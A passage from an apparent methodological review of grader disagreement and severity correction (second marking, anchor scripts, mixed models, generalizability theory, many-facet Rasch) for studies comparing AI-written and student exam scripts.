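At a calibration meeting, graders compare their marks for the same answers before they start on the main pile. University of Surrey (2020) guidance suggests that everyone mark some answers beforehand, discuss why they gave each mark, and keep the examples for reference during marking. The measured effects of such preparation are modest. Brooks describes a 1962 study by Black in which 19 school examiners marked the same English essay ten days after their briefing and gave it marks ranging from 24% to 54%. Black had no comparison with unbriefed examiners, so the briefing may have helped, but a lot of disagreement remained. In 1956 Edwards Penfold had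 markers help write the mark scheme before practising with it, but found no improvement on earlier results.

Exam boards also monitor examiners during marking. They mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile, typically about 5% of it, and retrain or stop anyone whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' marks. In this live data, the standard deviation of disagreement was 5.2% of the available marks, compared with 7.1% when Holmes and colleagues had the same papers marked without monitoring. Monitoring probably accounts for only part of the difference. Holmes and colleagues point out that boards tend to pick clear-cut answers for these checks, and that the examiners in their study knew no candidate's grade was at stake.

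Seniority made little difference. Team leaders' marks were 6.6% of the marks available away from the principal examiner's on average, and assistant examiners' 7.4%.

University moderation is usually lighter than this. It can correct a grader's severity, but most errors on individual scripts are found only if someone marks the script again. After the summer 2025 school exams, reviewers corrected an error in 38.8% of the marks they checked (Sherwood, 2025, *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*). This rate can't be applied to all marks, because people are more likely to request a review when a mark looks wrong.

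### Second marking, blind and not blind

Averaging two independent marks clearly improves reliability. Brooks describes a 1966 study by Head in which four teachers each marked 290 school biology scripts. The average correlation between two teachers was 0.64, and it rose to 0.84 when Head compared the combined marks of pairs. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts only 0.78, and some of the difference may have come from comparing pairs that had a teacher in common. In 1976 Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark 100 English essays, which gave 45 possible pairs. The least consistent pair was more consistent than the best single examiner, and choosing pairs at random worked almost as well as matching examiners deliberately.

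Averaging also pulls marks towards the middle, because a script keeps a very high mark only if both examiners give it one. When two examiners' marks correlate at 0.47, the standard deviation of the averages is 14% smaller than that of single marks. The gap in marks between AI and students stays the same, but it looks larger when measured in standard deviations. If single marks have a standard deviation of 8, a four-mark gap is 0.50 standard deviations before averaging and 0.58 after. Researchers who compare studies in these units need to know how many graders marked each script.

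These gains depend on the second marker not seeing the first mark. Suppose that two examiners' independent marks would correlate at 0.50, but the second sees the first mark and moves halfway towards it. If the first mark is 58 and the second examiner would have given 68, the recorded marks are 58 and 63. Every disagreement halves, and the correlation rises to 0.87, although neither examiner judges scripts any better. The average of the two marks is less reliable, at 0.62 compared with 0.67 for independent marks, because the first examiner's judgement now makes up three quarters of it.

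Agreement can also be inflated when the second marker doesn't see the first mark. Steele and Shaw (2022), in *Exploring the Value of Double Marking in Dissertation Assessments*, analysed 3,456 section grades that 36 markers gave to 288 sport science dissertations. The first and second markers were supposed to work independently, and they gave the same grade on an 18-grade scale 59.8% of the time. But Steele and Shaw had heard from colleagues that second markers try to guess the first mark to make the later discussion easier, and that markers change their grades on the sheets during that discussion, so they conclude that true agreement is probably lower.

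Steele and Shaw also report a kappa-like index of 0.114, which they consider unacceptable. The index comes from a statistical model and shouldn't be read as an ordinary kappa. For Cohen's kappa to be that low with 59.8% agreement, markers would have to agree by chance 55% of the time, which is hardly possible when grades are spread over an 18-point scale.

Official procedures can also make disagreement look rarer than it is. For third-year literature surveys, the University of York's *How is my work marked?* requires extra commentary when two marks differ by at least 10% and fall in different degree classes, or when only one of them is a pass. Marks of 61 and 69 would not count as a significant discrepancy. An AI study should therefore record each grader's mark before any discussion rather than rely on agreed marks.

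### Error or academic judgement

Researchers disagree about whether these differences are mistakes. School exam boards mostly treat them as error and the senior examiner's mark as correct. Edgeworth instead treated the consensus of markers as correct, as did Wiseman in a 1949 study that Brooks describes. Wiseman thought that experienced teachers should differ, because each notices different things in an essay. Wood and Quinn proposed an ideal amount of disagreement, at which the correlation between markers would be 0.50 to 0.60.

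The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same marks. On one AS history paper in the study by Holmes and colleagues, examiners' marks were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11% of the available marks. The whole team was lenient if the principal examiner is right by definition, but the principal examiner was severe if the consensus is right.

Cox objected in 1967 that adding markers doesn't improve agreement about what essays are worth and is "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied in 1969 that this is true only if each marker is self-consistent but barely agrees with the others. If markers agree to a fair extent, their average reflects a shared view of the scripts and becomes more reliable as markers are added. SEDA, a British association for university teaching staff, describes contrary evidence in *Most assessment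 involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024). In studies that a president of the British Psychological Society ran on his own degree programme, adding second markers made matters worse. This conflicts with the results for independent marks, and could happen if second markers are less expert or if examiners negotiate a mark instead of averaging.

Having an examiner mark the same script twice can help show how much of the disagreement between examiners is legitimate. An examiner with a distinctive but considered view of good work should give the script about the same mark each time. Wiseman selected his markers for this consistency. The programming graders in the study by Messer and colleagues mostly lacked it, so at least some of their disagreement must have been error.

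Researchers should average independent marks and correct for each grader's severity if disagreement between graders is error. If it is legitimate judgement, averaging is still a reasonable way to combine opinions, but correcting for severity overrides a standard that the grader may be able to defend. Averaging can also hide disagreement. Of the 30 instructors, 25 thought one of Henderson's two answers was better than the other, but they split about evenly over which one, so the answers would have similar average marks if the preferences were equally strong. Averages could hide the same kind of split over AI answers that reach the right result through weak reasoning.

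Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by comparing the marks each grader gave to AI scripts with the marks the same grader gave to student scripts. This accounts for severity without changing anyone's marks. How much the gap between AI and student marks varies from grader to grader also shows whether graders agree about the AI.

### How large a gap disagreement could hide

The correlations from Laming and Dracup allow a rough estimate of how far random disagreement could move the AI's average. The table shows how close that average should be to its true value 95% of the time. It assumes that marks have a standard deviation of 8, that one grader marks each script and that there are enough students to make the error in their average negligible.

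| Correlation between graders | 1 AI script | 3 AI scripts | 16 AI scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | ±11.4 marks | ±6.6 | ±2.9 |
| 0.72 | ±8.3 marks | ±4.8 | ±2.1 |
| 0.93 | ±4.1 marks | ±2.4 | ±1.0 |

With 16 scripts and the weakest agreement, an AI that is two or three marks worse than the students could easily appear level with them. Two independent, equally severe graders per script would narrow the range from ±2.9 to about ±2.1. GPT-4's average lead of about five marks at Reading is probably too large to come from random disagreement between graders. But with only three AI scripts, as in Reading's final-year module, poor agreement between graders could by itself produce a lead or deficit of that size. The ranges don't include variation in the quality of the model's answers, which would widen them.

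Differences in severity between examiners can hide a larger gap than this, and marking more scripts doesn't remove them. Across all the papers that Holmes and colleagues studied, team leaders and assistant examiners both gave marks that averaged 2% of the available marks above the principal examiner's. If the principal examiner had marked only student scripts and the others only AI scripts of equal quality, the AI scripts would have scored two marks out of 100 higher on a typical paper and 11 higher on that history paper.

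## Assigning scripts to graders and standardising each grader's marks

Researchers can arrange the marking so that differences in severity between graders cancel out, or they can estimate those differences and subtract them from the marks. Both methods depend on which grader marks which script, and researchers have to decide that before marking starts.

### Who marks what

The safest arrangement is for every grader to mark every script. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, gave five graders at Durham University the same 60 scripts, 30 written by GPT-4 and 30 submitted by students before ChatGPT was widely used. One grader's marks averaged 73 and another's 62, but each grader marked all 60 scripts, so their severity affected both groups equally. Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024), in *A comparison of Human,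 GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, used the same design for a physics coding course, with three graders and 100 submissions. Students scored about ten marks higher than the best group of AI submissions, and raising or lowering all of one grader's marks by the same amount would not change that difference.

Graders' severity cancels out only in comparisons between scripts marked by the same graders. In *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024), four graduate students each marked the same 90 AI-written physics solutions. If all four were strict, every solution's average mark is too low, and the study had no student scripts that could be used to detect this.

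This design is expensive, because four graders and 100 scripts require 400 readings. If each script goes to only one grader, 100 readings are enough, but then two explanations compete for any difference between graders:

A's average − B's average = difference in pile quality − difference in severity + chance

If grader A marked one set of tutorial groups and grader B marked another, the marks alone can't show whether a difference between their averages comes from the graders' severity or the quality of the scripts. If the researchers assigned scripts at random, the piles differ in quality only by chance, so a large difference between the averages is probably due to severity. *Quality control of examination marking*, from Cambridge Assessment, notes that on-screen marking makes it easier to allocate scripts at random and to split them by question. If one grader marks question 1 for everybody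 and another marks question 2, severity affects AI and student scripts equally, without any extra marking. This works less well when candidates choose their questions, as they did at Reading, because the students may favour a question with a lenient grader.

Researchers can improve on a simple shuffle by assigning the AI scripts and the student scripts separately, so that every grader gets the same share of both. If two graders differ in severity by six marks and a coin toss decides who gets each of 16 AI scripts, a grader's share will typically be 12.5 percentage points away from half, which shifts the AI's average by 0.75 marks. If each grader gets eight of the AI scripts, the shift is zero. The person assigning the scripts has to know which ones are the AI's, but the graders can still mark them blind.

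### Graders with no scripts in common

Giving each script to two graders does not always help. Suppose that four graders work in two pairs:

- Scripts 1–40 → graders A and B
- Scripts 41–80 → graders C and D

The marks show how A compares with B and how C compares with D. But if the first 40 scripts average 64 and the other 40 average 58, we can't tell from the marks whether the second batch is six marks worse, C and D are six marks stricter, or the gap is a mix of the two.

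*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a network in which two graders are linked if they have marked the same script. Researchers can compare the severity of two graders only if a chain of links connects them. Here, one script marked by both B and C would connect all four graders, although a comparison based on a single script would be very imprecise. Random allocation also solves the problem, because researchers then have reason to expect the two batches to be equally good.

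In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) analysed a computer vision exam at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Ten fixed pairs of graders each marked the papers of a separate batch of about 57 students. The 20 graders' average marks spanned 6.55 points out of 35. Differences between graders explained 5% of the variance in marks, but only a third of that was between members of the same pair, who had read the same papers. The rest was between pairs and could have come from differences in severity or between the batches.

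The average difference between the two graders in a pair ranged from −2.75 to +3.11 points, and in six of the ten pairs it was larger than chance would explain. The largest difference is equivalent to about nine marks out of 100. On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students, most pairs marked consecutive blocks of students whose ability varied widely, so we can learn even less about severity by comparing pairs.

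### Anchor scripts

An anchor script is one that several or all graders mark so that researchers can compare their severity. With four graders and 100 scripts, each grader might mark the same 20 anchors and a different 20 of the remaining scripts, for a total of 160 readings.

Anchors are efficient because the quality of the scripts cancels out when two graders read the same ones. Only their random errors remain:

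standard error of the severity gap = error SD × √(2 / number of anchors)

If random errors have a standard deviation (SD) of 5 marks, 20 anchors give a standard error of 1.6. Without anchors, researchers have to compare the averages of two random piles, so the standard error depends on the SD of the marks themselves instead of the error SD. If the marks have an SD of 10, piles of 25 scripts give a standard error of 2.8, about the same as six or seven anchors would give.

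| Arrangement for 100 scripts and four graders | Readings | Standard error of the severity gap between two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Every grader marks every script | 400 | 0.7 marks |
| 20 anchors, one grader for each other script | 160 | 1.6 marks |
| One grader per script, assigned at random | 100 | 2.8 marks |
| One grader per script, not at random | 100 | Unknown |

The precision of a comparison between two graders depends on how the anchors link them. If A and B share 20 scripts, B and C share another 20, and C and D share another 20, the comparison between A and D passes through three links, so its standard error is 1.6 × √3, or 2.7 marks.

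Many universities already collect similar data for their calibration meetings. Under the University of Bristol's *Marking, moderation and anonymity* rules, for example, all graders might first mark the same five randomly chosen scripts. Five scripts give a standard error of 3.2 marks, which is small enough to identify a very severe grader but too large to correct anyone's marks. The discussion may also change how strictly graders mark, so their earlier marks could exaggerate the differences that remain. Scarfe and colleagues report that the graders at Reading also held such a session. Their separate grades from before the discussion would have given at least a rough idea of how much their severity differed.

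It is better to scatter unlabelled anchors through each grader's pile, so that graders treat them like any other script and the researchers can check whether severity changed during marking. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that a grader's severity may differ from one candidate to another and that a grader's marks may depend on the previous script, so a single correction per grader is only an approximation.

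The anchors should include both AI and student scripts, because anchors written only by students won't reveal a grader's bias against AI writing.

The best test of how many anchors to use is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which compared 12 LLM essay graders with human marks. It found that 30–100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that this kind of correction can fix. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Each model still disagreed with the human marks on particular essays, because anchors can only be used to estimate how strict a grader is overall, not to identify which individual marks are wrong.

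### Four ways to correct the marks

Mean-centring is the simplest correction. It subtracts each grader's average and adds back a common one:

centred mark = mark − grader's mean + common mean

This treats severity as a fixed number of marks. A z-score also allows for graders who use more or less of the scale:

z = (mark − grader's mean) / grader's SD

A z-score of +1 means that the script is one standard deviation above that grader's average. Since few readers think about exams in these units, researchers often convert the result back into marks:

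rescaled mark = common mean + common SD × z

The fourth method is a regression with an indicator for each grader, which is a variable equal to 1 for that grader's marks and 0 for everyone else's. It estimates severity and the AI's lead together:

mark = baseline + AI lead × (1 for an AI script, 0 for a student's) + grader's offset + error

The regression compares AI and student scripts marked by the same grader, then averages those comparisons, giving more weight to graders who marked many of both. A grader who marked only AI scripts does not affect the estimate of the AI's lead. In the earlier example where an uneven split of scripts gave the AI a false lead of 1.5 marks, the regression would estimate a lead of zero, because neither grader gave the AI higher marks than the students.

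When scripts have more than one grader, the model can also include a term for each script. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed this method for crop trials in which researchers couldn't grow every variety in every block of land. It also works for anchor scripts and partial overlap between graders, with scripts in place of varieties and graders in place of blocks.

None of these methods can show whether the panel as a whole is too strict or too lenient. If every script were five marks better and every grader five marks stricter, the marks would be the same. Researchers usually assume that the graders' average severity is zero, so "the AI passed" means that it passed by the average standard of that panel. If they have a senior examiner whose standard they trust, they can measure severity against that standard instead.

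### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose grader A's marks have a mean of 62 and an SD of 8, and A gives an AI script 70. Grader B's marks have a mean of 56 and an SD of 4, and B gives a student script 62.

| | AI script (grader A) | Student script (grader B) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mark | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Centred on a common mean of 59 | 67 | 65 | +2 |
| z-score | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
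| Rescaled to mean 59, SD 6 | 65 | 68 | −3 |

The AI is eight marks ahead on the raw marks and three behind on the rescaled ones. Centring only reduces the lead. The adjustment for spread reverses it, because it counts six marks from the cautious grader B as more than eight from A. Researchers should therefore choose the correction before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick whichever answer they prefer.

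Rescaling assumes that the two piles were about equally good and equally varied. Suppose A and B have identical standards, but B received weaker scripts that were more alike. The raw marks are then right, and the AI script really is eight marks better. Rescaling lowers the AI script's mark by five and raises the student's by six, which creates an 11-mark error in the gap between them.

The means and spreads are the same in both cases, so they can't show which case applies. Random allocation makes the second case unlikely if the piles are large, and anchors test for it directly. If A and B give the same 20 scripts similar marks, the difference between their averages must come mostly from the other scripts.

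### Whether AI scripts count in a grader's average

An uneven split of AI scripts between graders can distort the averages used to correct for severity. Suppose two equally severe graders each mark 20 scripts, with each student script worth 60 and each AI script worth 70. If grader A gets ten AI scripts and grader B gets two, their averages will be 65 and 61.

Centring on these averages takes four more marks off each script A graded than off each script B graded. A graded most of the AI scripts, so the correction treats some of their quality as leniency by A. This reduces the AI's average lead from 10 marks to 8.1, even though the raw marks were right.

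One solution is to calculate each grader's mean from student scripts only. Both means are then 60, and the AI's lead is 10 again. The researchers know which scripts are the students', so they can do this after the marking without unblinding anybody. The regression also gives 10, since each grader marked the AI ten marks higher than the students. But if B happened to get unusually weak students, both methods would overstate the AI's lead, because B's AI scripts would be compared with a lower student mean.

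AI scripts can distort the spread too. If half of a grader's pile consists of similar AI scripts whose marks have an SD of 2, and the students' marks have the same mean but an SD of 8, the SD for the whole pile is only 5.8. A student eight marks above the mean would then have a z-score of 1.4 instead of 1.0. Calculating the SD from student scripts alone prevents this.

The choice makes little difference when there are few AI scripts. If they make up 5% of each grader's pile and score five marks more than students' scripts on average, as at Reading, they raise the grader's mean by a quarter of a mark. The choice matters much more when AI writes a third or more of the scripts.

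Researchers could also standardise a grader's marks against that grader's marks from earlier years. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) did something similar for student results, measuring them against the historical average and spread for each class, defined as one course taught by one instructor. Its regression also had a separate term for each class, which absorbs steady differences between instructors. In an exam study, using marks from before LLMs were available would also ensure that no AI scripts were among them. The method would fail if the exam or the grader's standards had changed since then.

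### Small piles and stray marks

A grader's mean is an estimate, and its standard error is the SD of the marks divided by the square root of the number of scripts. If the SD is 10, the standard error is 3.2 marks for 10 scripts and 1 mark for 100. Subtracting a mean based on 10 scripts therefore removes the grader's severity but adds the same random error, of about three marks, to every script in the pile.

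This gives a rough rule for when centring is worthwhile. It helps if severity varies between graders by more than the means vary by chance:

number of scripts per grader > (SD of marks / SD of severity)²

With an SD of 10 for marks and 3 for severity, each grader needs more than 11 scripts. Richards and colleagues gave each grader ten student scripts, so correcting with student means would have been risky. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 286 graders marked only five essays each, so centring could easily have added more error than it removed. With so many graders, though, differences in severity matter less because no single grader has much influence on an average. Researchers can also make a partial correction that is smaller for graders with fewer scripts.

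The SD is even harder to estimate. If marks are normally distributed, a grader's observed SD will typically be off by about 24% with 10 scripts, compared with 7% with 100. Centring is therefore safer than z-scores when each grader has few scripts, unless some graders clearly spread their marks much more widely than others.

A few bad records can also spoil a correction. In the second exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, nine students had a zero from one grader and a real mark from the other, because the system had stored missing marks as zeros. One such zero among 40 marks with a mean of 60 and an SD of 8 would lower the mean by 1.5 and raise the SD to about 12, which would shrink every z-score in the pile by a third. The 19-university team planned to replace the highest and lowest 3% of results in each class with less extreme values. Researchers studying exam marks should first check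 whether the zeros are real.

### Whether corrections have changed conclusions

Correcting for the grader can change a result even when every grader marks every script, as the Durham physics essays show. All five graders gave the AI slightly lower marks than the students, by 0.8 to 1.4 marks. Yeadon and colleagues pooled the 300 marks without adjusting for the grader and found an average gap of 1.1 marks, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). They concluded that AI and human authors were reaching parity.

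Pooling treats the differences in severity as random noise. The averages and spreads in the paper's appendix make it possible to remove them:

| Analysis | AI's deficit | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 marks pooled | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.107 |
| Each grader's mean removed | 1.1 | 0.56 | about 0.04 |
| Five marks averaged for each script | 1.1 | 0.61 | about 0.07 |

The last analysis is the most sound because it does not treat the five marks for one script as independent evidence about the AI. All three analyses show the same small deficit of one mark, but a consistent deficit with a p-value of 0.07 is weaker support for parity than the original result suggests.

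The correction also leaves most of these graders' disagreement in place. The same appendix implies an SD of about 4.1 marks for severity, 4.7 for random error and only 1.2 for the quality of the scripts. Removing severity would therefore reduce the typical difference between two Durham graders from about 7 marks to about 5, and the reliability of a single grader would still be only 0.06. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), which studied 55 physics scripts apparently from the same collection, reports that two graders' marks for a script differed by 6.84 on average and that the graders did not agree on how to rank the scripts.

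Corrections make more difference when graders mark different scripts and the result depends on rank. *Two cultures* (2020) describes a competition at Coventry University in which 11 assessors scored 44 bids for research funding, though not every assessor scored every bid. Thirteen bids won funding under the usual system. The article calls the effect of calibrating the scores dramatic and identifies two assessors as over-generous. But the true merit of the bids is unknown, so the change in ranking doesn't prove that calibration made it more accurate.

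Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers choose the true values. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items. With two assessors per item, simple averages were off by about 10 points. Fisher's method reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, while simple averaging needed more than six assessors per item to do as well. The benefit would be smaller in most exams, because severity in the simulation had an SD of 15 points, as large as the spread in the items' true values, whereas at Durham it was about 4 marks.

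Grading on a curve is another way to standardise. At the University of Maryland's law school, professors graded answers by OpenAI's o3 model on the same curve as their students' answers, and o3's grades ranged from A+ to B. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5, did not do noticeably better the next year. But grades on a curve depend on how the rest of the class does, so if the second year's students were stronger, GPT-5.5 could have written better answers than o3 and received the same grades.

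### Whether it is fair to alter marks

Some people object to using a formula to change a mark given by an academic who has read the work. A student who earned 62 from a careful grader may lose marks only because the other scripts in the pile were good. A severe grader's standard may also be the right one.

An AI study can avoid most of this objection by correcting a copy of the marks and leaving students' official results unchanged. Correcting official results can be defended on the grounds that uncorrected marks are unfair too, because they depend on which grader a student happened to get. Universities also rescale marks for other reasons. The School of English's *Calibration of Marks* explains that staff convert raw marks for some assessments to a scale between a high and a low reference mark, so that no type of assessment puts students at a disadvantage. That policy concerns differences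 between assessments, not between graders, but it allows a formula to change a mark in the interest of parity.

Correcting for a grader's severity is justified only as far as the evidence shows that the grader is severe. If scripts are allocated randomly and the piles are large, or if there are enough anchor scripts, a correction will usually make marks fairer. Otherwise, it may lower students' marks because their classmates are able, and it would be fairer to have a second grader mark the scripts in the suspect pile.

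## Statistical models that estimate grader severity

Centring takes a grader's whole deviation from the average off every mark, whether the grader read ten scripts or a thousand. A mixed model makes a smaller correction when there is less evidence. It starts from the regression with an offset for each grader and adds a term for each script:

mark = baseline + AI lead × (1 for an AI script, 0 for a student's) + script effect − grader severity + error

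The baseline is the average mark for student scripts, and the script effect is how much better or worse a script is than others of its kind. The model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. The baseline and the AI lead are fixed effects, which the model estimates as single unknown numbers. It treats the script effects and severities as random effects, drawn from two normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the spread of each distribution. It can separate the script effects from the error only if some scripts have more than one mark.

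### Shrinkage

Suppose that a grader's ten marks average six below everyone else's. The grader may be strict, or the ten scripts may have been weak. The model weighs these explanations by how much severity and marks usually vary:

estimated severity = observed deviation × *n* × severity variance / (*n* × severity variance + mark variance)

If severity has an SD of 3 marks and marks have an SD of 10, the variances are 9 and 100, and the model multiplies the raw severity estimate for a grader who marked *n* scripts by 9*n*/(9*n* + 100). With 10 scripts the multiplier is 90/190, or 0.47, so a raw estimate of 6 marks becomes 2.8. With 100 scripts the multiplier is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and the estimate becomes 5.4. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards zero.

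The table shows how far each kind of correction typically leaves a grader's marks from the right level.

| Scripts per grader | Multiplier | No correction | Full centring | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.0 marks | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 3.0 marks | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 3.0 marks | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Shrinkage helps even when a grader marks only ten scripts, too few for full centring, but it undercorrects graders who are truly extreme. A grader who is nine marks too strict and marks ten scripts would, on average, get a correction of about four marks. Shrinkage also requires a decent estimate of how much severity varies between graders, which is hard to get from a small panel. With five graders, the estimated SD is typically off by about a third through chance alone.

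Treating severity as random also affects the estimate of the AI's lead. Unlike the regression with fixed offsets, a mixed model also uses differences between graders. If graders who marked more AI scripts gave higher averages, the model treats this partly as evidence that the AI scripts were better. This extra information is useful if the researchers assigned scripts at random, but misleading if most of the AI scripts went to graders known to be lenient, in which case fixed offsets are safer.

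### Extra severity towards AI text

Correcting for general severity leaves a grader's particular dislike of AI text in place. Medical examiners raise the same problem. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* considers the possibility that an examiner is "hawkish" to one sex and "doveish" to the other. To allow for this, researchers add an interaction, a term that applies only to a particular combination of grader and script:

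mark = baseline + AI lead × AI + script effect − grader severity − extra severity × AI + error

AI is again 1 for an AI script and 0 for a student's, and each grader has their own extra severity. Suppose that two graders mark the same scripts and give these averages:

| | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 64 | 66 | +2 |
| Grader B | 60 | 56 | −4 |

On average, the AI scores one mark below the students. Relative to that gap, grader A is three marks more lenient towards AI text and grader B three marks harsher. Correcting only for severity on student scripts would lower A's marks by two and raise B's by two, but their averages for the AI would still be six marks apart.

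Suppose that grader C marks only AI scripts and gives them an average of 58. C could be strict with everybody or biased against AI text, and without C's marks for student scripts we can't tell which. Each grader therefore has to mark a fair number of both kinds of script. In the first Open University study, each grader marked five AI scripts and ten student scripts. If marks have an SD of 10, the difference between one grader's average marks for AI and student scripts has a standard error of 10 × √(1/5 + 1/10), or 5.5 marks, so only a very large bias would be detectable. Much smaller biases can be detected when all graders mark the same scripts, as A and B do.

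Researchers need to know how much graders vary in their extra severity toward AI writing, even if they can't measure it for each grader. If the SD is 3 marks and the panel has four graders, this variation alone gives the AI's average lead a standard error of 3/√4, or 1.5 marks, however many scripts they mark. Sixteen graders would halve that. Researchers can use a small panel to describe how those graders treated AI writing, but they need more graders to estimate how graders in general would treat it.

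The Durham physics essays show no sign that some graders were harsher on AI text than others. All five graders scored the AI about one mark below the students, and random error alone would usually make five such gaps differ by more than these did. If all five were equally harsh on AI text, though, the model would count that harshness as part of the gap between the AI and the students, and only a label experiment could separate it from a real difference in quality.

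### Generalizability theory

Researchers with a limited budget may have to choose between hiring another grader and setting another question. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps with this choice by splitting a single error term into several. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise it in a review of measurement theory. If every grader marks every question on every script, then:

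mark = average + script + question + grader + script–question + script–grader + question–grader + remainder

The first three terms after the average are script quality, how easy the question is and how lenient the grader is. The script–question term is a candidate's particular strength or weakness on one question. The script–grader term is one grader's liking for one candidate's work, and the question–grader term is a grader's leniency on a particular question. Researchers estimate the variance of each term from a pilot, then predict the reliability of designs they haven't tried:

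reliability = script variance / (script variance + script–question variance / questions + script–grader variance / graders + remaining variance / (questions × graders))

Suppose that the four variances are 36, 40, 8 and 48. The predictions are:

| | 1 grader | 2 graders | 4 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 questions | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 8 questions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Doubling the questions does slightly more here than doubling the graders. With four questions, reliability can't rise above 36/46, or 0.78, even with unlimited graders, because they would all read answers to the same four questions. The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't distinguish between adding questions and adding graders, so starting from 0.55 for one grader, it would predict 0.83 for four instead of 0.71.

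Real exams often follow this pattern. Peh and colleagues call the large script–question variance generalizability theory's most important empirical result for tests of performance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found a reliability of 0.81 with two human graders and two tasks, and adding a third grader raised it very little. A single human grader would have needed at least four prompts of each type to reach the study's target.

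The formula leaves out grader severity and question difficulty, which affect all scripts equally if everyone answers the same questions and has the same graders. To judge scripts against a pass mark, researchers have to add the variances of severity and difficulty to the error, as the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation does.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's lead, which may be large on one question and negative on the next. If the lead varies between questions with an SD of 10 marks, its average over eight questions, the total in ETH's two exams, has a standard error of 10/√8, or 3.5 marks, excluding any error from grading.

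### The many-facet Rasch model

A mixed model treats marks as ordinary numbers, so it assumes that going from level 1 to level 2 of a rubric is as big a step as going from 3 to 4. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, drops this assumption. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in which the chance of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version works with rubric levels and includes the grader:

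log(chance of level *k* / chance of level *k* − 1) = script quality − question difficulty − grader severity − threshold *k*

- The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a grader awards level *k* and not the level below it. Its unit is the logit. Zero logits means even odds, and 1 logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1.
- Script quality is what the researchers want to know. Each extra logit makes every higher level more likely.
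- Question difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the question, or on one criterion of the rubric.
- Grader severity is how much a grader lowers those odds. A grader with a severity of 1 treats every script as if it were 1 logit worse.
- The threshold is how hard it is to get from level *k* − 1 to level *k*. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced.

Take a rubric with four levels and thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and a script of quality 1 on a question of difficulty 0. The model predicts these marks:

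| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grader (severity 0) | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Strict grader (severity 1) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 2.5 |

The adjusted mark is the average that a script of the estimated quality would get from a grader of severity 0 on a question of average difficulty. For this script it is 3.1, whoever marked it. The size of the adjustment depends on the script. The strict grader lowers this script's mark by 0.6 of a level but would lower the mark of a script of quality 4 by only about 0.1, since nearly every grader would put it in the top level. Centring would add the same amount to both marks.

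The estimates of script quality and grader severity depend on each other, so a computer starts with rough values for both and adjusts them repeatedly until the marks the graders gave are as probable as possible. As with simpler corrections, the graders' sets of scripts must overlap or be allocated at random so that their severities can be compared. The scale also needs a zero point, so the average severity is usually set to zero.

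A Rasch model needs a modest number of levels with plenty of marks in each, which makes it awkward for percentages. Mignemi and colleagues sorted ratings from 0 to 100 into five bands. If researchers sorted marks by degree class, a 60 and a 69 would count as the same mark. A mixed model is easier to use for percentage marks, and a Rasch model for rubric levels.

To check the fit, researchers compare each mark with the one the model expects. The usual statistic for a grader is the infit mean-square:

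infit = sum of squared differences between actual and expected marks / sum the model predicts

A mean-square fit statistic of 1 means that the grader's marks vary as much as the model expects. A much higher value means that the marks vary in ways severity can't explain, perhaps because the grader reacted strongly to certain scripts. A much lower value means that the marks are suspiciously predictable, which can result from central tendency, the overuse of the middle of the scale. The manual for FACETS, Linacre's program for fitting the model, recommends values from 0.5 to 1.5 and advises caution above 2.

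### Hawks and doves among medical examiners

Doctors call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. A 1974 study of the UK exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians identified an "Examiner X", who had helped examine 367 candidates. Of these, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) applied the many-facet Rasch model to the exam's later clinical test, using 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004.

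The design was unusually good for measuring severity. Two examiners watched each candidate with the same patient at the same time, then marked independently on a four-level scale from "clear fail" to "clear pass". Examiners had different partners at different sittings, which linked them all together. But when the researchers analysed only two consecutive sittings, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups.

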